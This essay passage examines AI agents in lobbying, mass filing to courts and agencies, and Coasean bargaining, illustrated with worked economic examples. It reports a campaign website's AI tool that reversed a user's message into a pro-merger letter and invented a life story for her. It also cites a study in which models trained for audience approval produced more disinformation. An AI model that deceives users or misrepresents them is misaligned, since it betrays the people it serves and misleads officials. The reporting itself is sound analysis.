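The other case concerns Paramount's takeover of Warner Bros. Discovery, which California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had sued to block. In August 2026 a new nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians, asking them to press Bonta to support the deal. The Intercept (2026) reported accusations that the nonprofit was an "astroturf" group, one that imitates a grassroots movement. The group does not disclose its donors and says Paramount does not fund it directly. The Contrarian found that a group with nearly the same name had earlier texted residents of Knoxville,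 Tennessee, during a dispute over surveillance cameras.

The group's website offered to help people write to Bonta. Rachel Antell, who works on documentary archives, recounts in The Contrarian that she typed a 14-word message thanking him for working to block the merger. The site's AI system turned it into a letter supporting the merger and invented a life story for her, according to Techdirt's *Fake Consumer Group Using AI To Generate Fake Support For Paramount Merger* (2026).

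Opponents of the merger say that Bonta later gave way. Free Press blamed billionaires and the state's governor in its headline, *Attorney General Bonta Caves to Pressure from Billionaires and Gavin Newsom*. No evidence so far links the decision to the letters.

### Advocacy and impersonation

Putting someone's name on a letter without their approval is fraud, whether a consultant, a script or a language model wrote it. Identity checks could probably stop much of this fraud, but they would change nothing in the hypothetical furnace case, where the utility lobbies honestly under its own name and most households say nothing. We can't learn much from the scandals about how often such cases occur, because nobody investigates a lobbying campaign in which everyone behaved well.

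The Paramount letter tool shows why it matters whom an AI system serves. It looked like an assistant for whoever was typing, but it served the people who ran the website, and may have been perfectly faithful to them. Antell, from whom the tool needed only a name, was not its principal.

A British AI tool described in *Planning Magazine* sounds much closer to faithful advocacy for ordinary people. It lets residents register an objection, to housing projects for example, and then sends it to every project under review. If that is what its users want, it serves them well. Most of the people who would live in the new homes don't know it yet, so they are unlikely to have an agent writing in favour.

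### Does volume win, or money?

Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US federal agencies make rules, does not require agencies to consider how many comments they receive. Comments matter for the substance of their arguments. People have sent more of them anyway. Agencies published about 279,000 comments a year on regulations.gov from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, so much of the growth probably came before ChatGPT.

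Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, studied whether comments changed Environmental Protection Agency rules between 2010 and 2022. They used AI to split 29 proposed rules into 12,243 obligations, such as a deadline or a reporting duty, then checked which ones people had commented on and which the agency had revised. The agency revised 69% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest.

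That gap may exist only because controversial rules attract more comments and also change more. Within a single rule, the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The agency revised obligations about as often when commenters supported them (68%) as when they opposed them (62%), and most of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned. If the agency had simply counted comments for and against, it should have revised the opposed obligations more often.

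One specific suggestion may sometimes achieve more than thousands of emails. Spangher, Peale and colleagues (2026), in *DOCKET*, collected 42.3 million comments on rules from 44 federal agencies and matched the claims in them to provisions of the final rules. Agencies adopted the commenter's wording 11% of the time when a comment concerned a provision they later modified, and 26% of the time when it concerned one they added. Some of these changes would have happened without the comment.

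AI could help a tenants' union write such a paragraph, but it could also help the utility write one about every provision of every rule. Fan and Yao think the main inequality arises before an agency responds to anyone, because some groups are much better able to find and challenge the obligations that affect them. AI could help a small group do this much better.

Cheap letters seem to carry some weight in legislatures too. Cohen, Struthers and colleagues (2024), in *Can Low-Cost Advocacy Tactics Advance Legislation?*, a study from the University of California, Riverside's working paper series, examined 1,914 bills on climate-related subjects in California's State Assembly from 2001 to 2020. They compared registered lobbying, which is expensive, with letters of support to the committee considering the bill. They gave each bill that had letters a score for the number and variety of its supporters:

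score = ln(1 + N) × √(1 + S)

S is the number of supporters who wrote letters and were not major lobbyists. N measures how many kinds of group they came from, with less weight for kinds that sent few letters. It is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each kind's share of the letters. If one kind of group sends six of ten letters and four other kinds send one each, N is 1 / (0.36 + 0.04), or 2.5. Variety raises the score a lot, so 23 letters with an N of 3.2 score 7.0, about the same as 100 letters from a single kind of group.

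A bill without letters had about a 52% chance of getting through committee, and a bill that scored 7 had about an 84% chance, with all other variables held at their averages. Bills that lobbyists ignored passed more than 80% of the time, while bills with 50 or more recorded instances of lobbying had almost no chance of passing.

The letters may not have caused the difference. Groups may prefer to support bills that look likely to pass, and lobbyists may focus on bills that are already in trouble. The records also don't show which side the lobbyists were on. Cohen and colleagues left out individuals because they rarely write to these committees, so the results apply to small organisations and not to unorganised households.

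AI could also weaken the effect Cohen and colleagues found. A letter from a small vineyard means something to a legislator partly because the owner took the trouble to write. If a consultant's AI system can recruit a vineyard, a church and a cycling club in one afternoon, letters from varied groups become nearly as easy to produce as letters in bulk. However, California had an online portal for these letters by 2016, and the study saw no obvious rise in the number that groups sent, perhaps because sending them was never the hard part.

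Frank Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 policy issues in Washington for their book *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found only a weak link between a side's resources and its success. Rich groups often faced opposition from other rich groups. Existing policy also already reflected powerful groups' past victories, so those groups often needed only to prevent change.

Lobbying seems to be most effective at preventing change. Cohen and colleagues cite a study of more than 26,000 bills in three other states, which found that bills were less likely to get through committee when at least half of the lobbyists opposed them. If AI makes opposition cheaper for everyone, less will probably change. That would help consumers if it stopped a new tariff, but hurt them if it kept an old one in place.

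### Whose arguments AI makes, and how honestly

AI may also argue better for some principals than for others. Spangher and colleagues asked language models how proposed rules should change and compared the answers with real public comments. Only 18% to 30% of the AI feedback matched what people had said. The AI feedback tended to be general and to lack the citations and first-hand experience that people offered.

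Most of the models agreed most closely with comments from government bodies and industry, and least with those from labour unions. They reproduced up to 68% of the claims in government comments but as few as 26% of the claims in union comments. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of person did not remove the skew.

A union with its own lawyers could get around this by giving the system its arguments and its members' experiences. A household that types one sentence into a chatbot may get a comment that leaves out what the household would have said itself, and it might not notice. This would mostly affect the people with the least help.

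Models may become less honest if developers train them to win an audience's approval. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), Batu El and James Zou had language models write competing sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences, then trained the models on the results. In the election task, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. In the sales task, a 6.3% gain in sales came with 14% more deceptive marketing. This happened despite instructions to stay truthful.

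The audiences were AI models playing people, none of them a regulator with a technical staff. Officials may be harder to fool, and they can refuse to meet again with a lobbyist who lies to them. A utility that appears before the same board every year has a reputation to protect, so its faithful agent would have a reason to be accurate that the agent of a front group set up for a single campaign would not.

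### What nobody has measured

No study seems to have tested whether AI has shifted influence between concentrated and diffuse interests. Researchers would need to know which submissions AI helped to write, who paid for them, and what officials would have decided otherwise. Southern California's regulator could not establish which submissions AI had helped to write even in a campaign whose vendor was publicly known. Research on current models also has not yet shown whether a better AI letter changes an official's vote, or whether total lobbying spending has stayed the same as letters have become cheaper, as Tullock's model predicts.

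To test whether AI helps small groups such as tenants' unions and local charities, researchers could give a good AI system to a random half of several hundred groups and count how often agencies adopted each group's suggestions. This experiment would not show what happens when the utilities also have AI. For that, researchers would need to compare many similar decisions before and after both sides adopted it.

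They would also need to watch what happens to people who never use AI. Plummer told *Planning Magazine* that the more AI comments officials receive, the less credible all comments become. If that is right, the loss would fall mainly on diffuse interests, such as those of households, which can usually do no more than write in. A utility whose letters lose credibility still has engineers, lawyers and meetings with the staff.

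## When cheap filing overloads shared institutions

Regulators can put less weight on comments they no longer trust. Judges and benefits officers have less freedom because they must decide every case people file, or at least study it long enough to turn it away. Their attention is a shared resource, and each new filing uses some of it.

The effort of filing used to limit the demands on shared institutions' attention. Few people would spend an evening writing up a minor grievance. A faithful AI agent spares its principal that work, so it files whenever the principal can expect to gain anything at all. The principal wants this, but it makes everyone else in the queue wait longer.

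Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, use the term "agentic flooding" for a surge in requests that AI agents cause and that strains a public service. The requests can also become longer. In German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages.

### Effort as a filter

Suppose 1,000 people have claims that an ombudsman could settle. The claims have values spread evenly from $0 to $100, but a claim is worth nothing to its owner unless the ombudsman's office reads it. The office has time to read 400 of them. If filing takes an evening that each person values at $60, only the 400 people with claims worth more than $60 will file, and the office will read them all.

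Now suppose AI makes filing free. All 1,000 people file, and the office can't tell which claims are strong without reading them, so it picks 400 at random to read. Only 160 of those are among the best 400, and the average value of the claims it reads drops from $80 to $50.

Every agent was right to file. The office has a 40% chance of reading a $5 claim, so filing it gains the claimant $2 on average. But it also uses an average of 0.4 readings that would have gone to other people's claims, which are worth about $50 each, so those people lose $20.

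Even so, the claimants as a group are better off. Under the old system they gained $32,000 but used $24,000 worth of evenings on filing, which left $8,000. With free filing they gain $20,000 and keep all of it. Even the owner of a $90 claim does better, because a 40% chance of $90 is worth $36, while a certain $90 that takes $60 worth of effort leaves only $30. The old system selected the right claims, but the effort of filing used up three-quarters of their value, much as Tullock's rivals use up a prize by competing for it.

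Whether cheap filing does harm therefore depends on things the example leaves out, such as a claim's effect on other people. A complaint that exposes a dishonest bank, for instance, protects the bank's other customers. The filter would have been worthwhile if reading a claim benefited society as a whole more than twice as much as it benefited the claimant.

Some claims are also worth far more than others. Someone about to lose a $1,000 benefit would gladly spend an evening to make sure their claim is read, and is much worse off when claims are chosen for reading by lottery.

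Finally, turning claims away takes time. If turning one away takes a tenth as long as reading one, the office can read only 333 of the 1,000 claims, and everyone with a claim worth more than $90 is worse off than before.

### Who the filter kept out

An evening's paperwork is harder for someone who is ill, works two jobs or struggles with official language, a difference the example leaves out. Schmitz and colleagues note that such obstacles mostly deter poorer and more vulnerable people, and that some governments keep them to hold down the number of claims.

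Suppose that 400 of the 1,000 people find filing effortless and the other 600 find it impossible, regardless of how good their claims are. Before AI, the office reads the 400 claims it receives, which are worth $50 on average and include 160 of the best 400. After AI makes filing effortless for everyone, the office picks claims at random, and their average quality is the same. The only change is that the 600 now have the same chance of being read as everyone else. If the people with the strongest claims had found filing hardest, the average quality would improve.

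The office could also use AI to read the claims. A perfect system would find the best 400 without adding to staff hours. A system that sorts strong claims from weak ones and is right four times in five would mark 440 as strong, 320 of them correctly. The office would have time to read 400 of those 440, which would include 291 of the best 400.

| Situation | Best 400 claims that the office reads | Value of all claims read | Cost of filing | Claimants' net gain |
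|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filing costs everyone $60 | 100% | $32,000 | $24,000 | $8,000 |
| Filing is free, office picks at random | 40% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| 400 people can file easily, 600 can't file | 40% | $20,000 | $0 | $20,000 |
| Filing is free, AI sorts with 80% accuracy | 73% | $26,500 | $0 | $26,500 |
| Filing is free, AI sorts perfectly | 100% | $32,000 | $0 | $32,000 |

The last two rows may be too hopeful, because the claimants' agents would learn to write whatever gets past the sorting system. If weak claims come to read just like strong ones, the office will again be picking at random unless it can check something the agents can't write, such as bank records.

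Private institutions also rely on the effort of filing to limit how many claims they handle. A health insurer may refuse a treatment expecting that few patients will appeal. If patients' AI systems can write appeals in a minute, the insurer has to review many more of its refusals. Some of those refusals will have been wrong, and a patient too sick to argue may have had a better case than a healthy one with time to spare. The extra appeals would then benefit patients even though they add to the insurer's work.

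### Did the effort carry information?

Job applications offer the clearest evidence that it did. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short projects with written proposals. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job and used click data to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

Before language models were common, making a proposal one standard deviation better tailored helped a worker's chances as much as cutting the bid by $26, when bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted success. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored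 ones tended to have taken less effort. The professor's recommendation letters lost value for the same reason.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without written proposals. Employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, but the total gain to workers and employers fell by only 1%, partly because workers no longer spent time writing. As in the ombudsman example, the proposals were an informative filter but took a lot of time to write. The simulation removes the signal completely, so these hiring figures don't measure what has happened since.

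Federal courts in the United States are a harder case because judges can't hire the lowest bidder. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) analysed about 2.8 million civil filings from 2008 to 2025. The share of plaintiffs without a lawyer was 11.33% before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. The share rose by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before the release and by about three a year afterwards. The change remained after adjustments for the pandemic, the district and the type of case.

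Cohen-Sasson searched 12,842 complaints, mostly about civil rights and other statutory rights, for stylistic traces of AI writing. Among complaints that didn't use a court's standard form, the share with strong traces was 13.9 percentage points higher than the same test found before ChatGPT. Judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, although the flagged ones cited more legal authorities. Plaintiffs who filed flagged complaints were also more likely to be filing for the first time, so a few habitual litigants can't explain the pattern.

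The effort of filing may therefore have kept out somewhat weaker lawsuits, but the gap is modest, and about four in ten of the flagged complaints were not dismissed. AI use that leaves these traces also seems too rare to explain the whole rise. The extra filings by people without lawyers make up about 35% of the later total, well above the 13.9% flagged, although the test would miss a plaintiff who only asked a chatbot for advice. Cohen-Sasson presents all of this as association, not proof of cause. Overall, average quarterly filings rose only 2.9%, because plaintiffs with lawyers filed slightly fewer cases.

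Consumer complaints may be an exception. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang, 2026) cites research in which complaints written with AI help were more likely to get relief from companies. Clearer writing may help a person with a valid complaint more than it helps a plaintiff whose case has no basis in law.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

Schmitz and colleagues looked for surges in submissions to public services in 12 countries and found 84 cases linked to AI, across 11 of the countries. They started with 2,288 candidate services and kept a case only if officials or another credible source had attributed the change to AI. Officials had done so in 58 of the 84 cases. In most cases, people had apparently used AI to write the text and then submitted it themselves. This is good evidence that officials in many places see AI contributing to surges, but it doesn't show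 how much of any surge AI caused, and some of the increases began before ChatGPT was released.

Complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the American agency that passes people's complaints to banks and credit agencies, are the most dramatic example. The CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026) gives these totals:

| Year | Complaints | Average growth per year since previous row |
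|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

Complaints to the CFPB had almost tripled before ChatGPT existed. Complaints about credit reports account for 88% of the 2025 total. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) lists several other causes, including credit repair firms, social media influencers who tell followers to complain, and people who complain more than once. One person can also complain about up to four companies in a single session. American Banker's *CFPB complaints skyrocket amid efforts to defund, cut staff* adds another cause, a scam that went viral on TikTok in 2025.

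We can measure AI's share at least partly. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 and estimated that AI had helped write about 18% of the text by the end of that period. The increase since 2023 accounts for 48% of the complaints in 2024. Even if nobody would have filed the AI-assisted complaints without AI, AI writing on that scale would explain less than half of that year's growth. It could explain more of the growth in 2025, which the estimate doesn't cover.

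The CFPB and consumer advocates disagree about whether the new complaints are genuine. The bureau blames "bad actors" who use AI to send duplicate and spurious ones. The National Consumer Law Center said in January 2026 that the numbers reflect real mistakes in credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

Neither side's evidence is very strong. Companies returned about 8% of the complaints they received in 2025 as suspected fraud, but a single credit agency made more than 90% of those returns. According to the CFPB, the three big credit agencies reported corrections or other non-financial relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. That suggests many of the extra complaints had some merit, but the companies didn't all define relief the same way, and an agency might delete an accurate entry to avoid investigating.

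In Congress, the scarce resource is the time of the lawyers who draft members' bills in the House Office of the Legislative Counsel. *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel* (2025) reports that they received 5,623 requests in the first 60 days of the Congress that began in January 2025, up 72% from 3,271 two years earlier. Burke, who heads the office, did not name AI as a cause. The number of bills that members introduced had already grown from 6,536 in 2015–16 to 9,709 in 2021–22, almost entirely before ChatGPT's release.

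By August 2026, people who knew the office were blaming AI directly. *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026) relays Politico's interviews with eight current and former officials. An anonymous adviser said the office's lawyers spend more time fixing AI-written bills than they would need to write them from scratch. Nobody has published a count of such bills, so the evidence for this burden is testimony.

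The Office of the Legislative Counsel was already under pressure. Its lawyers' average experience fell from 15.5 years in 2018 to 12.1 in April 2025, while their number grew by 55%. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) traces the problem to the mid-1990s, when the House tax committee began to want finished legal text before it debated a bill. Before then, expert drafters of tax law would question congressional staff about a policy before writing anything. AI lets a member's office skip talking to the experts altogether.

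Some of this burden comes from poor work, such as when an AI system can't tell whether a member needs a tax credit or a tax deduction. Such a system isn't yet competent enough to be a faithful agent. Better systems would need less correction, but they would also tempt every office to request more bills.

The evidence on British planning is thinner. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* mentions planning objections, but Schmitz and colleagues describe consultations on local plans, which set out where building is allowed. Responses to these consultations have become longer and more numerous, and officials have begun using AI to analyse them. Nobody seems to have counted AI-written objections to individual building projects.

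Other British institutions report more work too. *Generative complaints* gathered three years of monthly figures from a dozen bodies that investigate complaints from the public and found a broad upward trend, but none of the bodies seems to have formally analysed AI's role. People certainly have an incentive to file with AI. A columnist in Computer Weekly estimated that an AI agent could appeal against a home's council tax band with one click, for about 12p.

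Scientists face a similar queue at arXiv, a server where they post papers and moderators check submissions. In 2026, arXiv limited each author to two new papers a month. This suggests that the moderators were under pressure, but not how much of that pressure came from AI. A limit per author also does little if the growth comes from more people submitting. And because AI helps scientists do more research, the limit presumably holds back some papers worth the moderators' time.

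### Where the strain falls

So far, most institutions have coped. Schmitz and colleagues judge the effects moderate, with the more serious cases in courts and tax appeals, where a successful filing is worth money or the law requires officials to process filings. The CFPB still sent out 97% of the complaints it forwarded to companies in 2025 within a day. Delays appeared at the credit agencies that had to answer them. By mid-2025 all three big agencies were taking more than 50 days on average to respond, close to the 60-day limit. TransUnion had earlier taken about 40.

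Governments responded in 56% of the cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, and in 17% they made filing harder. The CFPB has also made filing harder. Since February 2026, it has required people to agree to a set of statements about their eligibility before they can complain about anything from a mortgage to a debt collector. NCLC's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three* calls these statements onerous and says the bureau is putting obstacles in the way of people who need help. An extra form barely slows someone whose AI agent fills it in, so it may mostly stop people who still file for themselves.

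## Could AI agents bargain their way to efficient outcomes?

Many disputes reach a court or regulator because the people involved couldn't settle them privately. If AI agents made private deals easy enough, fewer disputes might need an official. This hope rests on an argument the economist Ronald Coase made in 1960.

### Coase's argument

Suppose a factory's smoke costs each of ten neighbours $5,000 a year, or $50,000 in total, and a filter that stops the smoke costs $33,000 a year. If the neighbours have a legal right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because paying them to put up with the smoke would cost at least $50,000. If the factory has a right to smoke, the neighbours can offer it $40,000 a year to fit the filter. The factory then makes $7,000 a year after paying for the filter, and each neighbour pays $4,000 to avoid a loss of $5,000. The factory fits the filter either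 way, and the law only determines who pays for it.

If the filter cost $70,000, the smoke would continue whichever side had the legal right. Neighbours with a right to clean air would sell the factory permission to pollute for between $50,000 and $70,000.

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that the law must first settle who has which rights, since nobody can trade a right that nobody clearly holds. If trading then costs nothing, the final use of resources maximises the value of production and is "independent of the legal position". In one of his examples, an English case from 1879, a confectioner's machinery was so noisy that the doctor next door couldn't listen to his patients' chests. The court stopped the machinery. Coase pointed out that if the machinery had earned the confectioner more than it cost the doctor, the confectioner could have paid the doctor to put up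 with the noise.

Economists call this the Coase theorem, although Medema (2020) found that they disagree about what it claims and assumes. Every version requires clear rights and deals that are easy to make and can be enforced. The claim that the outcome is the same whoever holds the right also requires that people's wealth doesn't affect the price they would pay or accept.

Coase called costless trading "very unrealistic", since transaction costs prevent many deals. He thought government regulation was especially likely to help with smoke pollution, because it usually affects many people.

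### Prices for noise, traffic and buildings

Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), argues that AI could remove most of these costs. Everyone would have a personal agent with information about what they would accept and at what price, for example that they tolerate loud music on Saturdays but not on Sundays. A family whose child has asthma would charge diesel lorries a high "clean air fee" to use their street, and each lorry's agent would either pay or reroute the lorry. A neighbour in labour could drive through for free.

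The same system would settle disputes over new buildings. A developer's agent would look for a price that every homeowner would accept, and the developer would build only if the site was worth that much. Krier suggests that homeowners pool their agents in a voluntary bargaining club to stop any one owner from holding out for a very large payment. Each owner privately enters the smallest payment they would accept, and software combines these minimums into one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

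Krier adds two safeguards. People who keep making very high claims would pay a tax on them. A group that blocks a project would have to compensate everyone who loses as a result, such as tenants who would have paid lower rents. Courts would still enforce the deals, and the law would still forbid some things no matter how much anyone offered to pay.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, are more cautious. They agree that AI agents could make it much cheaper to search, negotiate, verify identities and enforce commitments. Agents can also run many negotiations at once and wait months for a better offer, because their time costs so little. But firms may respond by making their prices harder to compare, and people may send more offers and applications than anyone can read, because each costs so little to send. Many economists once expected the internet to even out prices,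 and it mostly didn't. Shahidi and colleagues therefore treat the overall effect on welfare as an empirical question. They also write mainly about markets, where a dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere more easily than a homeowner can move away from a factory's smoke.

Cheap agents should help most when preparing to negotiate is expensive. The deal over the $33,000 filter creates a gain of $17,000, so an even split gives each side $8,500. If the neighbours must first spend $9,000 on lawyers and engineers, they won't start negotiating, because the factory has no reason to reimburse them afterwards. They could try to agree beforehand to share the bill, but *Transaction Costs and the Robustness of the Coase Theorem* (2001) shows that those talks would also have preparation costs. An AI system that did the preparation for $50 would remove this obstacle, but others would remain even if talking were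 free.

### When neither side knows the other's price

Suppose a band wants to rehearse late one Saturday, and its neighbour has a right to quiet. The rehearsal is worth between $0 and $100 to the band, and the noise would cost the neighbour between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely. Each knows only their own figure. If they made every worthwhile deal, the average gain would be $16.67 (or 1/6, if values run from 0 to 1).

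The agents won't make every worthwhile deal, because each has a reason to bluff. Suppose both name a price and trade at the midpoint if the band's offer is at least as high as the neighbour's demand. In equilibrium, the band offers two-thirds of its value plus $8.33, and the neighbour demands two-thirds of the cost plus $25. If the rehearsal is worth $60 and the noise costs $40, the band offers $48.33 and the neighbour demands $51.67, so the deal fails even though it would have created a gain of $20.

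With these strategies, they trade only if the band's value exceeds the neighbour's cost by at least $25. A gap of size d, measured on the scale from 0 to 1, has probability density 1 − d, so the average gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = 1/4 to d = 1, which is 9/64

The gain is $14.06, about 84% of the possible $16.67. About 44% of worthwhile deals fail, but they are the ones that would have gained the two sides the least.

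Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other rules can do better in this example. They also proved a general result for any buyer and seller whose private values are independent and spread continuously over overlapping ranges. Unless an outsider adds money, no set of rules can produce every worthwhile trade and no others while leaving each person free to refuse.

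To see why, suppose an honest broker wants both sides to tell the truth. The broker can charge the band the neighbour's cost, $40, and pay the neighbour the band's value, $60. Neither side's own claim affects its price, so neither gains by lying. But the broker loses $20, which is the entire gain from the deal. The broker would lose an average of $16.67 per Saturday.

Replacing the band and the neighbour with faithful agents doesn't change this result, because a faithful agent bluffs whenever bluffing helps its principal. Having both agents confide in a trusted AI mediator wouldn't be enough either, since the theorem holds even with a perfectly trustworthy mediator.

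Still, the loss is limited. *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best trading rules always achieve at least half of the possible gains. *Second-Best Trade Is Half Efficient in Multidimensional Markets* (2026) extends this guarantee to a broad class of markets with many kinds of goods. The impossibility theorem also assumes that an extra dollar matters equally to people whatever they already have. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) shows that two people can sometimes trade efficiently if they are risk-averse enough or if their wealth strongly affects what they want.

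AI could reduce the loss by verifying facts. For example, a band that has sold tickets for Sunday's concert can prove that it needs to rehearse. But the neighbour would then have reason to ask for more, so the band's agent might keep the ticket sales secret. AI also can't verify how much someone enjoys a quiet evening, because there is no record of it.

Committing in advance looks more promising. Myerson and Satterthwaite mention earlier work showing that rules can elicit honest reports and produce fully efficient outcomes if people can't withdraw after learning how much the outcome is worth to them. In January, before either side knows which Saturdays will matter, the band and the neighbour could agree to let an AI system decide who gets each Saturday of the year. Each might regret the agreement on some evenings, but both could expect to gain over the year. Agents that reliably enforce such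 agreements would make them much more practical.

Agents that know their users very well could make bargaining worse. *Optimal information structures in bilateral trade* (Schottmüller, 2023) studies people who know their own values only roughly. Suppose the band knows only whether the rehearsal is worth more than $33, and the neighbour knows only whether the noise costs less than $67. If they trade at $50 whenever both answers are yes, they get 89% of the possible gains. With slightly finer categories and the best rules, they can get 97.5%. They do better than with exact knowledge because they have fewer opportunities to bluff. Krier wants agents to learn exactly what people want, but an agent that worked out its user's value to the cent could reduce that share to 84%.

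### When everyone has to agree

In a market with many buyers and sellers, private information matters less, because someone who bluffs can lose the deal to a competitor. Schottmüller cites Wilson's 1985 proof that an auction where both sides name prices is efficient if there are enough buyers and sellers. Private information matters more when a large group must reach a single decision together.

In *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) studied yes-or-no decisions that need everyone's consent. They proved that, under mild conditions, if people's private values are independent, the chance of an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. In one of their examples, this happens even though everyone knows yes is the better answer.

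Suppose each homeowner near a building site would accept some minimum payment between $0 and $20,000, with every amount equally likely. The developer's total profit is known to be $15,000 per homeowner. The average minimum is $10,000, so a project affecting many homeowners is almost certain to be worthwhile.

| Homeowners | Chance that the project is worthwhile | Chance that it goes ahead under the best voluntary rules |
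|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 88% | 63% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 21% |
| 100 | almost 100% | less than 0.01% |

With 100 owners, one owner's claim hardly affects the decision, so everyone has a reason to claim $20,000. Under rules that reward honesty, the developer would have to pay nearly every owner that much, but it can afford only $15,000 each.

The hypothetical deal over the furnace rule, in which a million households each pay the gas utility $50, has the same problem in reverse. Each household's agent would do best to report that its user values clean air very little.

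Verification could help a great deal here. Suppose an AI appraiser could estimate each owner's minimum to within $2,000 from facts such as the home's position and resale value, rather than the owner's claims. The developer could then offer each owner the estimate plus $2,000. Everyone would accept, and the average payment would be about $12,000, which the developer can afford. But if the estimates could be wrong by more than $5,000, the developer would have to add more than $5,000 to each offer to ensure that everyone accepted. The average payment would then exceed $15,000, and large projects would usually fail. The method would probably work better for estimating the value of lost sunlight than the value of an owner's attachment to the street where she grew up.

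### Is honesty the best policy in a bargaining club?

Krier gives two reasons for club members to be honest. A member who exaggerates may cause the deal to fail and get nothing. If the deal succeeds, everyone gets the same "common clearing price", so no member is paid more for exaggerating.

That second reason is true for most members but not for the one with the highest minimum. If everyone must agree to a common price, it can't be lower than the highest minimum in the club. Suppose the highest minimum among ten owners is $14,000. The owner with that minimum can claim $15,000, and the developer will still pay, so exaggerating earns that owner (and everyone else) another $1,000. Since nobody knows whose minimum will be highest, every agent has some reason to exaggerate.

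Even if all ten owners were honest, the club would usually fail. The developer can pay a common price of at most $15,000, and the chance that all ten would accept it is only 5.6%. The best voluntary rules would achieve 21%.

The club could instead pay each owner the most that owner could have claimed without making the deal fail. Each owner would then do best by reporting their true minimum. But suppose the ten owners' minimums add up to $100,000, and the developer has $150,000 to spend. Any one owner could have claimed $50,000 more than their minimum, so the club would have to pay each of the ten their minimum plus $50,000, for a total of $600,000.

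A less demanding voting rule would work much better. If the developer offers each member $15,000 and six of the ten votes bind the whole club, the project has a 92% chance of approval. Members would have no reason to lie, because their votes can't change the price. But the club would be less voluntary, because a member whose minimum is above $15,000 could be outvoted and lose up to $5,000. Members might accept that risk if they joined before they knew what anyone would want to build. AI could enforce this commitment and check that nobody was running ten agents to collect ten payments, but it couldn't make an owner join.

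### The advantage of staying out

Coase's reasoning starts with everyone at the table. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, add an earlier stage in which people decide whether to take part at all. In their model, those who join then bargain perfectly. The results range from fully efficient to extremely inefficient, and even very small transaction costs can destroy the efficient equilibrium. (Mancur Olson was the second author, and the problem is a close relative of free-riding in large groups.)

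The factory shows how this happens. If the factory has a right to smoke, at least seven of the ten neighbours must join to pay for the $33,000 filter, because each gains $5,000 from it and six would gain only $30,000. If seven split the cost equally, each pays $4,714 and comes out $286 ahead, while each of the three who stay out gains the full $5,000.

In one equilibrium exactly seven join, and none of them leaves, because the deal would then collapse. But if joining costs each of them $300 in time and fees, which is more than the $286 gain, this equilibrium no longer exists. Everyone would also prefer to be one of the three who stay out. If nothing determines who joins and each neighbour joins with the same probability, that probability is about 13.5% in equilibrium, and the chance that at least seven join is about 1 in 15,000.

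Agents could cut the $300 to a few cents and draw lots to decide which seven should pay. This might work for ten neighbours who trust the draw. But unless everyone had committed to the draw beforehand, a neighbour picked to pay could refuse and hope that one of the three who weren't picked steps in. An agent's reason for staying out is also a reason to refuse that commitment.

Excluding people who don't pay isn't always a solution either. *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2011) examines goods that a group can keep from outsiders, such as a shared electricity supply. Some people may still do better by letting others arrange the supply and negotiating for access later, and the result can be inefficient even with clear rights and no transaction costs.

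Dixit and Olson suggest a kind of coercion to restore efficiency. In the factory example, a local council could charge each of the ten neighbours $3,300 for the filter, leaving each $1,700 better off. For the furnace rule, the equivalent would be a $50 levy on every household. AI could make the levy easy to calculate and collect, but someone with public authority would have to impose it, and both the utility and the households could lobby that person.

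### Hold-outs and the tax on high claims

A hold-out wants to be the last person whose signature the developer needs, and to charge for it. Better agents may make holding out more common. *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024) studies groups in which everyone must agree and each member can announce a minimum share that may become binding. These announcements can cause wasteful delay. A principal could make such a commitment very effectively by using an AI agent that can't accept less than its stated minimum.

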